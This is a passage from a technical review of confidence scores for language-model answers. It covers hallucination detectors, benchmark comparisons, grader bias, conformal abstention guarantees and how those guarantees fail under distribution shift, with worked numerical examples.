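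A developer could instead define "normal" as the inputs expected in use. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, did this with small decoder-only models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B. He treated non-toxic messages as the reference and toxic ones as out-of-distribution (OOD), and did the same with similar pairs, such as ordinary messages and spam. Here, an input is OOD if it is unlike the reference, even if similar text was in the pretraining data.

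Some of the apparent success came from message length. One score detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared messages of similar length. Other scores ranked the groups backwards. On hateful tweets, a distance score based on nine measurements of the model's internal states had an AUROC of 0.444, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A classifier trained with labels on the same measurements reached 0.644, so the measurements contained useful information, but a greater distance did not mean that a tweet was more abnormal.

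The reason lies in how distance combines position and spread. For a group of texts with mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average Mahalanobis distance from the reference is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MD}] = (\nu-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)$$

Suppose a one-dimensional reference group has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average squared distance of its members from that mean is 1. For an OOD group with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the average squared distance from the reference mean is 0.5² + 0.25, or 0.5. The OOD group's centre is farther from the reference mean, but its members are closer on average because they cluster tightly. The hateful tweets had this pattern.

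The reversal doesn't always occur. The same kind of distance score ranked spam correctly, and of ten earlier comparisons, five were above chance and five were inconclusive. Correcting the spread doesn't reliably help. When Saghir equalised the spread of the two groups, the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hateful tweets but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam. The correction also required knowing which texts were OOD, so nobody could apply it to new messages. A developer who wants to use distance as a warning has to check its direction on labelled examples of the shift in question.

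## Confidence scores that replace perplexity

Perplexity and distance scores each measure a single answer, which can be probable and typical but still wrong. A system can instead draw on more information by comparing several answers to the same question, asking the model to judge its own answer, training a classifier on the model's internal activations, or using an outside verifier.

| Approach | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
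|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | The model's text, and token probabilities for some versions | About ten more answers, plus comparisons between them |
| The model's own estimate | The model's text, or the probability of one token | One short extra request |
| Activation classifier | Hidden states, and graded answers for training | Very little after training |
| Outside verifier | The answer and a source to check it against | A search, plus a run of a second model |

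### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when asked again. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect confabulations, measures how much the answers vary in meaning:

1. The model answers the same question several times, often ten, with random sampling.
2. A smaller model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
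3. The software gives each group $C_m$ a probability. If it has only the text, it uses the group's share of the answers. If it has token probabilities, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in the group and divides by the total for all the answers.
4. It computes the entropy of the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_m P(C_m)\log P(C_m)$$

Suppose that seven of ten answers name KRAS G12C as the target of the drug sotorasib, two name G12D and one names G12V. The entropy over these three targets is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.80 nats (using natural logarithms). If all ten answers are worded differently, the entropy over wordings is log 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. It would be 2.30 even if all ten answers meant G12C, but the semantic entropy would then be 0.

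In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) object that the grouping, and therefore the entropy, can depend on the order of the answers. For example, the smaller model might match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the software compares each new answer with the first member of each group, the order B, A, C gives one group and an entropy of 0. The order A, B, C gives two groups and an entropy of 0.64. Li and Du instead let an answer belong partly to several groups.

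A more serious weakness is that sampling can't expose a falsehood that the model repeats every time. If a model always answers that Edison invented the telephone, all ten answers fall into one group and the entropy is 0, the same as for a correct answer it always gives. Ten samples can also miss a small amount of uncertainty, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will give it ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

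Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detectors in *PARALLAX* and found a case where agreement between samples was a sign of error. One detector measured how much a model's internal activations varied across ten samples. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was 0.27, far below chance. They attribute this to myths that the model states confidently and with little variation.

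### The model's own estimate

The simplest way to get a model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct is to ask it for a percentage along with the answer, which works with any chatbot. Even well-calibrated percentages are useful only if they vary from answer to answer.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes the confidence estimate from the model's token probabilities instead. In the version Agnimo and colleagues tested, a second prompt repeats the question and the proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is true or false. The confidence score is the probability that the next token is "True". If the developer hides token probabilities, the system can send this prompt ten times and count how often the model replies "True". Another version first shows the model ten of its own sampled answers, which take extra computation to generate.

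Both methods rely on the same knowledge that produced the answer, so a model that has learned the false claim that Edison invented the telephone may well rate it as true.

### Classifiers trained on activations

An activation classifier learns from graded examples what the model's hidden states look like when it is wrong. A basic version works as follows:

1. The model answers a set of questions, and people or another model grade the answers.
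2. The software records a hidden state $h$ for each answer, for example at the last token in one layer.
3. It fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the following formula predicts the grades:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

4. For a new answer, it puts the new hidden state into the formula.

This resembles SAPLMA, a classifier Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, SAPLMA added about a tenth of a second per prompt, while a sampling-based method needed ten more runs of the model.

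Outsiders can't read the hidden states of most commercial chatbots. *Grounding Probes* (2026) gets around this by passing the chatbot's text through a second, open model and classifying that model's hidden states. The classifier works only with that second model, at the layer and numerical precision it was trained on.

Reliable hallucination detection may be impossible without answers graded as wrong. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies an idealised detector that receives only correct statements and can query the model without limit. Its task is equivalent to a classic problem of learning a language from examples, which is known to be very hard. Reliable detection becomes possible once the detector also receives labelled examples of incorrect statements.

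### An outside verifier

A verifier compares the answer with evidence from outside the model. AlignScore, for example, is a small model trained to estimate whether one text supports another. The system finds a relevant document, gives the document and the answer to AlignScore, and uses the result as a confidence score. The claim-by-claim graders described earlier make this comparison more thoroughly but require more computation.

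A verifier doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer, and it can catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time. But it depends on finding the right document, which is harder for obscure subjects.

### Forty-six scores on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores on the same answers from three open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. They used four tasks:

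- **Supplied text** uses RAGTruth. Any response with a marked passage counts as an error.
- **Short answers** uses questions based on Wikipedia pages.
- **Long answers** uses longer responses checked against Wikipedia. An F1@32 below 0.5 counts as an error.
- **Invented entities** asks about things that don't exist. Failing to abstain counts as an error.

The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors, averaged over the three models. It includes the number of tokens and AlignScore for comparison, but they are not among the 46.

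| Score | Supplied text | Short answers | Long answers | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Total log-probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Contradictions among samples | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
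| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| AlignScore, with a reference text | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Perplexity has an average AUROC of 0.52 across the four tasks, barely above chance and well below the 0.62 for token count alone. Much of the problem comes from dividing by length. Total log-probability uses the same token probabilities without that division, and its AUROC is 0.20 higher on supplied text and 0.24 higher on invented entities.

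Response length helps predict errors on RAGTruth because a longer response has more chances to contain a marked passage. For Llama 2 13B, the share of responses that count as errors rises from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

Semantic entropy is best suited to short answers, where it beats perplexity but does worse than counting the groups (0.73). On supplied text, it does worse than chance. One likely reason is that two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so neither implies the other and the method treats them as disagreeing.

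Claim-conditioned probability does well on all four tasks and needs only one answer. At each token, it takes the ten most probable alternatives and keeps those that agree with or contradict the chosen one. Suppose that after "She was born in", a model gives "Porto" a probability of 0.3, "Lisbon" 0.2 and "1871" 0.4, and writes "Porto". Perplexity uses the 0.3. Claim-conditioned probability excludes "1871", which neither agrees with nor contradicts "Porto", and uses 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. The score therefore doesn't penalise a model for choosing among several true things to write. The confidence score is the product of these ratios over the whole answer, so one doubtful token can lower it sharply, which avoids much of the dilution described earlier.

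P(True) is close to chance or below it on every task. Agnimo and colleagues tested small models from 2023 because RAGTruth has human annotations for their responses. But P(True) was not much better with the larger and newer Llama 3.3 70B, for which Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured an AUROC of 0.68 on TruthfulQA, 0.60 on HaluBench (a set of questions from several fields), and 0.55 on RAGTruth.

AlignScore leads on three of the four tasks, but its scores in the table relied on reference texts that a deployed system would often lack. For short answers it could compare the response with the correct answer, and for invented entities its reference was a stock refusal. With the source Wikipedia page as the reference instead, its AUROC was still 0.81 for short answers and 0.67 for long ones.

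The figures for invented entities are less certain than they look, because Llama 2 7B correctly abstained on only 72 of the 2,000 questions. Its AUROC depends on how each score ranks those 72 responses against the 1,928 where it failed to abstain.

The best score also depends heavily on the task. Agnimo and colleagues ranked the scores separately for each task and model, then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. For the same model on different tasks, the average correlation was only 0.09 to 0.13. For the same task with different models, it ranged from 0.30 on invented entities to 0.71 on long answers. A developer who picked the best score for short questions would have little reason to expect it to work well on summaries.

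### Moving a classifier to a new domain

The benchmark doesn't include classifiers trained on graded answers. These often look much better than the other scores on the data they were trained for, then fail on other data. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* with five open models and six subjects: trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and computer code. For each subject, they trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from how much a small selection of individual neurons contributed to the model's output. The average AUROC was 0.783 on new questions from the same subject and 0.563 on a different subject.

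They conclude that different subjects involve different "hallucination neurons". The drop is convincing, but this explanation is less so. When they retrained a classifier on the same subject with a new random seed, the two sets of neurons overlapped by only 47% on average. The tasks also differ in more than subject. In the financial task the model labels the sentiment of a sentence, and in the coding task it judges whether a program has a security flaw, so many of the errors are wrong labels rather than invented facts.

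Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a similar gap between test sets. With Llama 3.3 70B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench but 0.46 on RAGTruth. Poor transfer doesn't fully explain the low score, because RAGTruth was difficult even for classifiers trained on it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that none of the 22 detectors beat chance on RAGTruth, but their table gives an AUROC of 0.78 for the detector based on variation in activations.

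Some of the high scores come from how researchers build test sets. HaluEval, for example, pairs a correct answer with a hallucinated one written by ChatGPT. A simple word comparison of the two answers, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's classifier, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. The word comparison also reached 0.77 on HaluBench, so even the 0.91 there may partly reflect wording.

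*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a similar drop. A direction in the hidden states separated prepared pairs of answers with an AUROC of 0.943, but reached only 0.477 on text the model generated. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained classifiers on two question sets and tested them on a third, and neither its new method nor a plain linear classifier transferred robustly. *HACK* (2025) reports that training a classifier on data from another model makes it worse at detecting a model's own hallucinations.

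*Grounding Probes* reports more encouraging results. Its classifiers transferred from RAGTruth to HaluEval's questions with AUROCs between 0.837 and 0.943, though they did less well on its dialogues and summaries. But HaluEval is a weak test of transfer, because the wording alone reveals a lot about which responses are hallucinated. The classifiers also needed a new threshold for flagging answers on HaluEval.

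In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report better transfer on the easier question of whether the model has enough information to answer. They compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention with the highest among all other tokens. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811 across ten models and three datasets. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining often act too late to reverse the decision.

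A small classifier that reads these parts directly chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did, and the gains carried over to new test sets. But a model can still answer an answerable question incorrectly, so this classifier would miss many ordinary factual errors.

### When the score and the grader share a bias

Every AUROC in this section depends on labels from a grader. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence score, they hide some of its value but don't favour one score over another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for this case, which simplifies to

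$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

Here $a$ is the share of accepted answers that are right, and $b$ is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, where the grader does the accepting and rejecting. If both are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every score's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the order of the scores doesn't change.

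Grading errors can change the ranking of confidence scores when a score and the errors depend on the same thing, such as answer length. Consider 50 short answers and 50 long ones, with half of each group right. A score that depends only on length, with lower confidence for long answers, has a true AUROC of 0.5, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Now suppose the grader judges short answers perfectly but rejects every long one, as ROUGE often does when the reference answer is brief. It accepts the 25 correct short answers and rejects the other 75. If we pair each accepted answer with each rejected one, the rejected answer has lower confidence in two thirds of the pairs and the same confidence in the rest, so the measured AUROC is about 0.83.

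Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect using eight confidence scores and seven graders, on four question sets and four open models. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the scores. Answer length, used alone as a confidence score, did well when the grader compared words or embeddings, but came last when the grader was a model that judged correctness. On 450 answers labeled by people, the model graders matched the labels best and showed the least length bias.

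Length is the clearest example of a bias that can affect both a confidence score and the measure of correctness used to evaluate it. Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words could also make a model less certain and reduce the overlap with a reference answer. Using the same model to grade answers and to score confidence could create a shared bias too.

*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much the performance of confidence scores can drop when the labels change. It tested the scores on three question sets, first with ROUGE labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the average AUROC when the prompt contained no sample answers. EigenScore measures how much hidden states vary across repeated answers.

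| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE | Llama 3.1 8B, model grader | Mistral 7B, ROUGE | Mistral 7B, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

EigenScore was the best of the three for both models under ROUGE, but semantic entropy was the best under the model grader. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Perplexity's AUROC fell most on Mistral's answers to real Google queries, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall because it divides the difference by the lower figure, but relative to the original AUROC the fall is 31%.

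Another experiment lengthened the answers without adding information by repeating their sentences. For Mistral's answers to the Google queries, one repetition raised the AUROC under ROUGE from 0.852 to 0.935, and four raised it to 0.964.

Semantic entropy held up best when the labels changed, though its lead over simpler scores was small. With five sample answers in the prompt and the model grader's labels, its average AUROC was 0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral. Scoring by the average length of the ten sampled answers gave 0.721 and 0.713. Perplexity did slightly better than semantic entropy for Llama (0.784) but much worse for Mistral (0.635). These labels also count refusals as hallucinations, so the scores may partly detect refusals.

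Length can also be a real warning sign, since people marked the errors in RAGTruth and longer responses still contained more of them. To test whether a score adds anything beyond length, Agnimo and colleagues compared RAGTruth responses of similar length. The AUROC of token count then fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. Total log-probability and claim-conditioned probability stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 for Mistral, but were near or below chance for both Llama models.

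## Selective generation and its guarantees under shift

A selective system shows an output only if its confidence score passes a threshold, and abstains otherwise. The developer sets the threshold using old questions with known answers, then applies it to new ones. Some methods come with a proof that errors will stay below a chosen limit, but the proofs assume that the new questions resemble the old ones.

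### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Write $g_i$ for the confidence score of answer $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. With $n$ questions and a threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[g_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[g_i \ge \tau]}$$

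Suppose five answers, sorted from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Lowering the threshold one answer at a time gives these values:

| Answers shown | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 80% | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 100% | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it is the mean of the selective risks at evenly spaced levels of coverage (*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, 2021). Here the area is 0.197, and lower is better. The abstention curves of Ren and colleagues are similar but use quality ratings.

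The area under the risk-coverage curve doesn't show the trade-off at the threshold a developer will use. A clinic that can tolerate 5% errors needs to know how many questions the system can answer at that error rate, but the area averages over many thresholds the clinic would never consider.

The area also weights confident mistakes heavily. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can improve in both accuracy and ranking and still get a worse area. Suppose systems A and B each answer ten questions. A gets its most confident answer and its two least confident answers wrong, while B gets its fourth to seventh most confident answers wrong. A is more accurate (70% against 60%) and its confidence score has a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.50), but its area is worse (0.324 against 0.307).

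Traub and colleagues propose averaging the errors over all questions instead, as in the last column of the table. This gives 0.16 for the five answers, 0.13 for system A and 0.22 for system B, so A now ranks first. On a large test set, the new area depends only on accuracy $a$ and AUROC:

$$\text{area} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, replacing the old area measure with the new one changed the three top-ranked scores on five of the datasets. In one dataset examined closely, the confident mistakes were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, so the old measure may also magnify errors in the reference answers. But someone who plans to show only the most confident tenth of answers has good reason to care about mistakes among them. For that person, the selective risk at the intended coverage is more useful than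 either area measure.

### From graded questions to an error bound

Conformal methods choose a threshold from graded examples and prove a limit on future errors, without assuming anything about how the model works. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply the idea to whole answers:

1. The developer sets aside $n$ questions with known answers, called the calibration set.
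2. The model answers each question, and the software computes a confidence score. In one version, the model samples ten more answers and counts how many agree with the first.
3. For each possible threshold $\lambda$, the software counts the wrong answers $W(\lambda)$ that the system would have shown.
4. It picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{W(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate. With 199 questions and a limit of 5%, the system may show at most nine wrong answers on the calibration set. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the system gets the next question wrong. The chance that the system shows a wrong answer to a new question is then at most 5%.

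This limit applies to errors over all questions, so selective risk can be much higher. If the system answers only a fifth of the questions, a quarter of its answers can be wrong without exceeding the limit. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues offer stricter versions that hold for, say, 95% of calibration sets.

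The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score leads to more abstentions. In one test, Gemini Pro answered puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, with a 10% limit on wrong answers and 3,200 calibration questions. It gave wrong answers to about 8% of the questions with either of two scores, but it abstained on 12% with a score based on agreement between samples and 23% with total log-probability. Dividing the log-probability by length, as perplexity does, never improved the score.

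The guarantee also depends on the grader. The puzzle answers were long, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a model to grade them and calibrated it against 100 human judgements. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, so a measured rate of 8% could mean a true rate as high as 13%.

### Limiting selective risk itself

Selective risk is harder to bound because it can fall as well as rise when the system answers more questions. In the five-answer example, it falls from 1/3 to 1/4 when the fourth answer is added. Conformal abstention avoids this problem because lowering the threshold never reduces the number of wrong answers shown.

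An earlier method tracked selective risk with a running total. Each accepted answer subtracts $\alpha$ if it is right and adds $1-\alpha$ if it is wrong, so the selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the total is zero or less. The method accepted as many answers as it could while keeping the total on the calibration set slightly below zero. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the method's risk exceeds the promised limit, even though all the questions come from the same source. Searching many thresholds for the one that accepts the most answers can select a threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data only by chance.

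Their replacement starts from a cautious threshold, the anchor, that is already known to be safe. It then lets the system go past at most $h$ further calibration answers. The simpler of their two conditions is

$$(1-\alpha)\,h \le (n+1)\,\eta\,(1-q), \qquad \eta = c_0(\alpha - r_0)$$

where $c_0$ and $r_0$ are the anchor's coverage and selective risk, and $q$ is a bound on the chance that the anchor looks unsafe on the calibration set. Suppose the limit is 10% and the anchor answers half of all questions with 5% errors. With 999 calibration questions, $q$ is about 0.016 and $h$ can be at most 27. Coverage can therefore rise from 50% to only about 53%, although the anchor makes half as many errors as the limit allows. Wang and colleagues found useful gains on three question sets but also report that the method is conservative when the anchor has little margin. In practice, the developer also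 needs a separate graded set to establish that margin.

A guarantee doesn't add to a model's knowledge. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six datasets, and the highest average accuracy among accepted answers is 75.0%.

### Removing doubtful claims

A system can delete the doubtful parts of a long answer and keep the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) call this conformal factuality in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their system splits an answer into claims and scores each one, for instance by counting how many of five resampled answers also contain it.

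In the biography of Marta Falcão, the invented botanist, suppose the supported claims are that she was a Portuguese botanist (score 5), was born in Porto (4) and discovered a moss (3), while the unsupported claims are about 1871 (2) and Lisbon (1). The lowest safe threshold for this answer is 3, because keeping only claims that score at least 3 removes both unsupported claims.

The developer finds the lowest safe threshold for each of $n$ calibration answers, sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest, and uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ for all new answers. With nine calibration answers and $\alpha$ at 20%, this is the eighth. If a new answer comes from the same source, its own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions relative to the other nine. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth, in which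 case every remaining claim has support.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this with GPT-4 on 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For biographies, removing roughly half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. For questions typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised it by about 15 points. The standard deviation across random splits of the data was about nine points, partly because each split had only 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing.

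Deleting claims works less well for a chain of reasoning, where a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to this case by requiring the remaining steps to make sense together.

An answer with no claims left also counts as factual. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that receive a reference text and found that strict targets often left answers empty or uninformative. They recommend reporting the share of answers that are not empty, and whether what remains is enough to answer the question. They also found that a small model that checks each claim against the reference text did at least as well as large models prompted to state their confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

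### When new questions differ from the old ones

All these guarantees rely on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration and test examples would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy it. If the test questions are harder or come from a different group of users, a test example is no longer equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration examples, and the proof fails.

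Selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, can rise just because the mix of questions changes. Suppose accepted answers are wrong 5% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones. If answers to hard questions make up 10% of the accepted answers, the selective risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%. If their share grows to 50%, the risk rises to 17.5%, even though the model, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of question are the same.

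Chen and colleagues deliberately violated the assumption. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on answers from a smaller model, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. It fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. With some scores, factuality still met the target after the change of model, but filtering with those scores removed many true claims, and the result did not hold consistently for other models.

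Even a change of settings can invalidate a threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied the original form of conformal prediction, which returns a set of options that should contain the right one. They varied only the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the target was for 90% of the sets to contain the right option. The sets did so 90.2% of the time when calibration and use had the same settings, but only 63.9% of the time on average when the settings differed.

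In the four-word example from the first section, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of "your" from 0.15 to about 0.07, so a cutoff of 0.1 would include the word before the change and exclude it afterwards. The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches instead made the sets larger than necessary.

### An early experiment with mixed questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, asked whether a system could learn to abstain on kinds of questions it had never seen. They trained BERT on SQuAD, whose questions have answers in an accompanying Wikipedia passage. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as one about news articles.

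On this mixture, the model's highest answer probability was a misleading measure of whether its answer was right. At a probability of 0.6, answers were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on the other questions. Any single threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

Kamath and colleagues trained a small classifier, which they call a calibrator, to predict whether an answer was right. Its inputs were the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the answer and the passage. They trained it on examples from SQuAD and from a third dataset that differed from both SQuAD and the unfamiliar half of the test. The table shows how many questions each method could answer at two levels of accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of datasets.

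| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Highest probability, model also trained on the third dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

More than half of the improvement came from using a calibrator, and the unfamiliar examples added 2.4 points at 80% accuracy. These examples helped most when the third dataset resembled the unfamiliar one. When the test questions all came from one source, the calibrator was barely better than using the highest probability.

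Refusing every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers, since the model answered 40% to 48% of these questions correctly in four of the five datasets. Part of the remaining error also came from grading. For one pair of datasets, 62% of the confident "mistakes" that the researchers read were acceptable answers that didn't exactly match the reference.

These coverage figures come from the test answers. They measure how well each method ranks answers, but a developer without the test answers would not have known where to set the threshold for 80% accuracy.

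### Repairing a shifted threshold

The most direct repair is to grade answers to some new questions and choose the threshold again. This restores the guarantee as long as later questions resemble the new ones, but it may reduce coverage. When Chen and colleagues added false claims to the calibration answers at the same rate as in the test answers, factuality returned to the target, but many more answers were empty. When they added too few, factuality stayed well below the target.

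*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) considers repeated shifts, in which a system receives one kind of input after another and may get a graded batch after each change. The method is designed to keep selective risk below a limit throughout, and it updates the model only if the update improves results on the new inputs without worsening them on earlier ones. After each change, the developer has no grades for the new inputs until a batch arrives.

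Reweighting avoids the need for new grades by counting some old examples more heavily. The weight of a question is its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In the example of easy and hard questions, each hard answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each easy one gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted error rate on the old data is 17.5%, which is the correct rate for the new mix.

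Reweighting the calibration answers works only if the error rate on each kind of question stays the same and the calibration set contains every kind. It also makes the estimate noisier. If 20 of 200 accepted calibration answers were to hard questions and carried half the total weight, the set would be about as informative as 72 equally weighted answers.

Real questions aren't labeled "easy" or "hard", so the weights need estimating too. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates them from graded examples from the old domain and ungraded prompts from the new one, using a model that turns prompts into embeddings. A setting controls how conservative the method is. At low values, the method adapts more closely to the new domain but may miss its target when the shift is severe.

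Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, show that their method works far better when the weights are known. It issues a certificate only if it can guarantee both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage on the new questions. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued a certificate in 583 with the exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. None of these certificates was wrong. A standard weighted conformal method clearly violated at least one of the two limits in 40 settings, though it was not designed to guarantee both. When the shift was from SQuAD to questions about news articles, Liu and colleagues' method could not certify any threshold. They also prove that if a developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of data is enough in general.

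A developer who knows which kinds of question to expect can instead set a separate threshold for each. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops risk control by group. If selective risk is at most 5% on easy questions and on hard ones, taken separately, it is at most 5% on any mixture of the two. Setting thresholds by group requires enough graded examples in every group and a way to assign each new question to a group. The guarantee does not cover kinds of question that nobody anticipated.

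To handle changes in temperature and precision, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate a threshold for each combination of the two settings and use the most cautious one. The guarantee then holds for each of those combinations, but the sets of options may be larger than necessary.

### Who bears the cost of abstention

A system that abstains more often also withholds more right answers. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the information a question required, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average was at least 0.90. On 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the models answered 87.6% of the time, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions. But about 69% of the abstentions withheld a right answer. Abstaining is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right answer does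 good. This ignores the extra computation of making three requests per question instead of one.

Someone still has to handle the questions a model declines to answer. If a help desk model's coverage falls from 85% to 60% after a shift, staff receive 40 of every 100 questions instead of 15, and users wait longer. A guarantee on selective risk can still hold when this happens, so a developer who monitors only the error rate would miss the problem.

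Abstention can also affect one group much more than another. Suppose a system answers 90% of 900 questions about well-documented places and 30% of 100 questions about poorly documented ones. Its overall coverage is 84%, but people asking about poorly documented places get no answer 70% of the time. Their questions are also the least likely to appear in a calibration set.

The answers a group receives may also be worse. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining can widen accuracy gaps between groups even while average accuracy improves. It leaves the fairness of unequal coverage to future work. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, address part of that problem by adjusting an existing classifier to meet limits on both abstention and unequal treatment. The method needs only unlabelled examples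 to meet those limits, but the accuracy of the result still depends on the original classifier.
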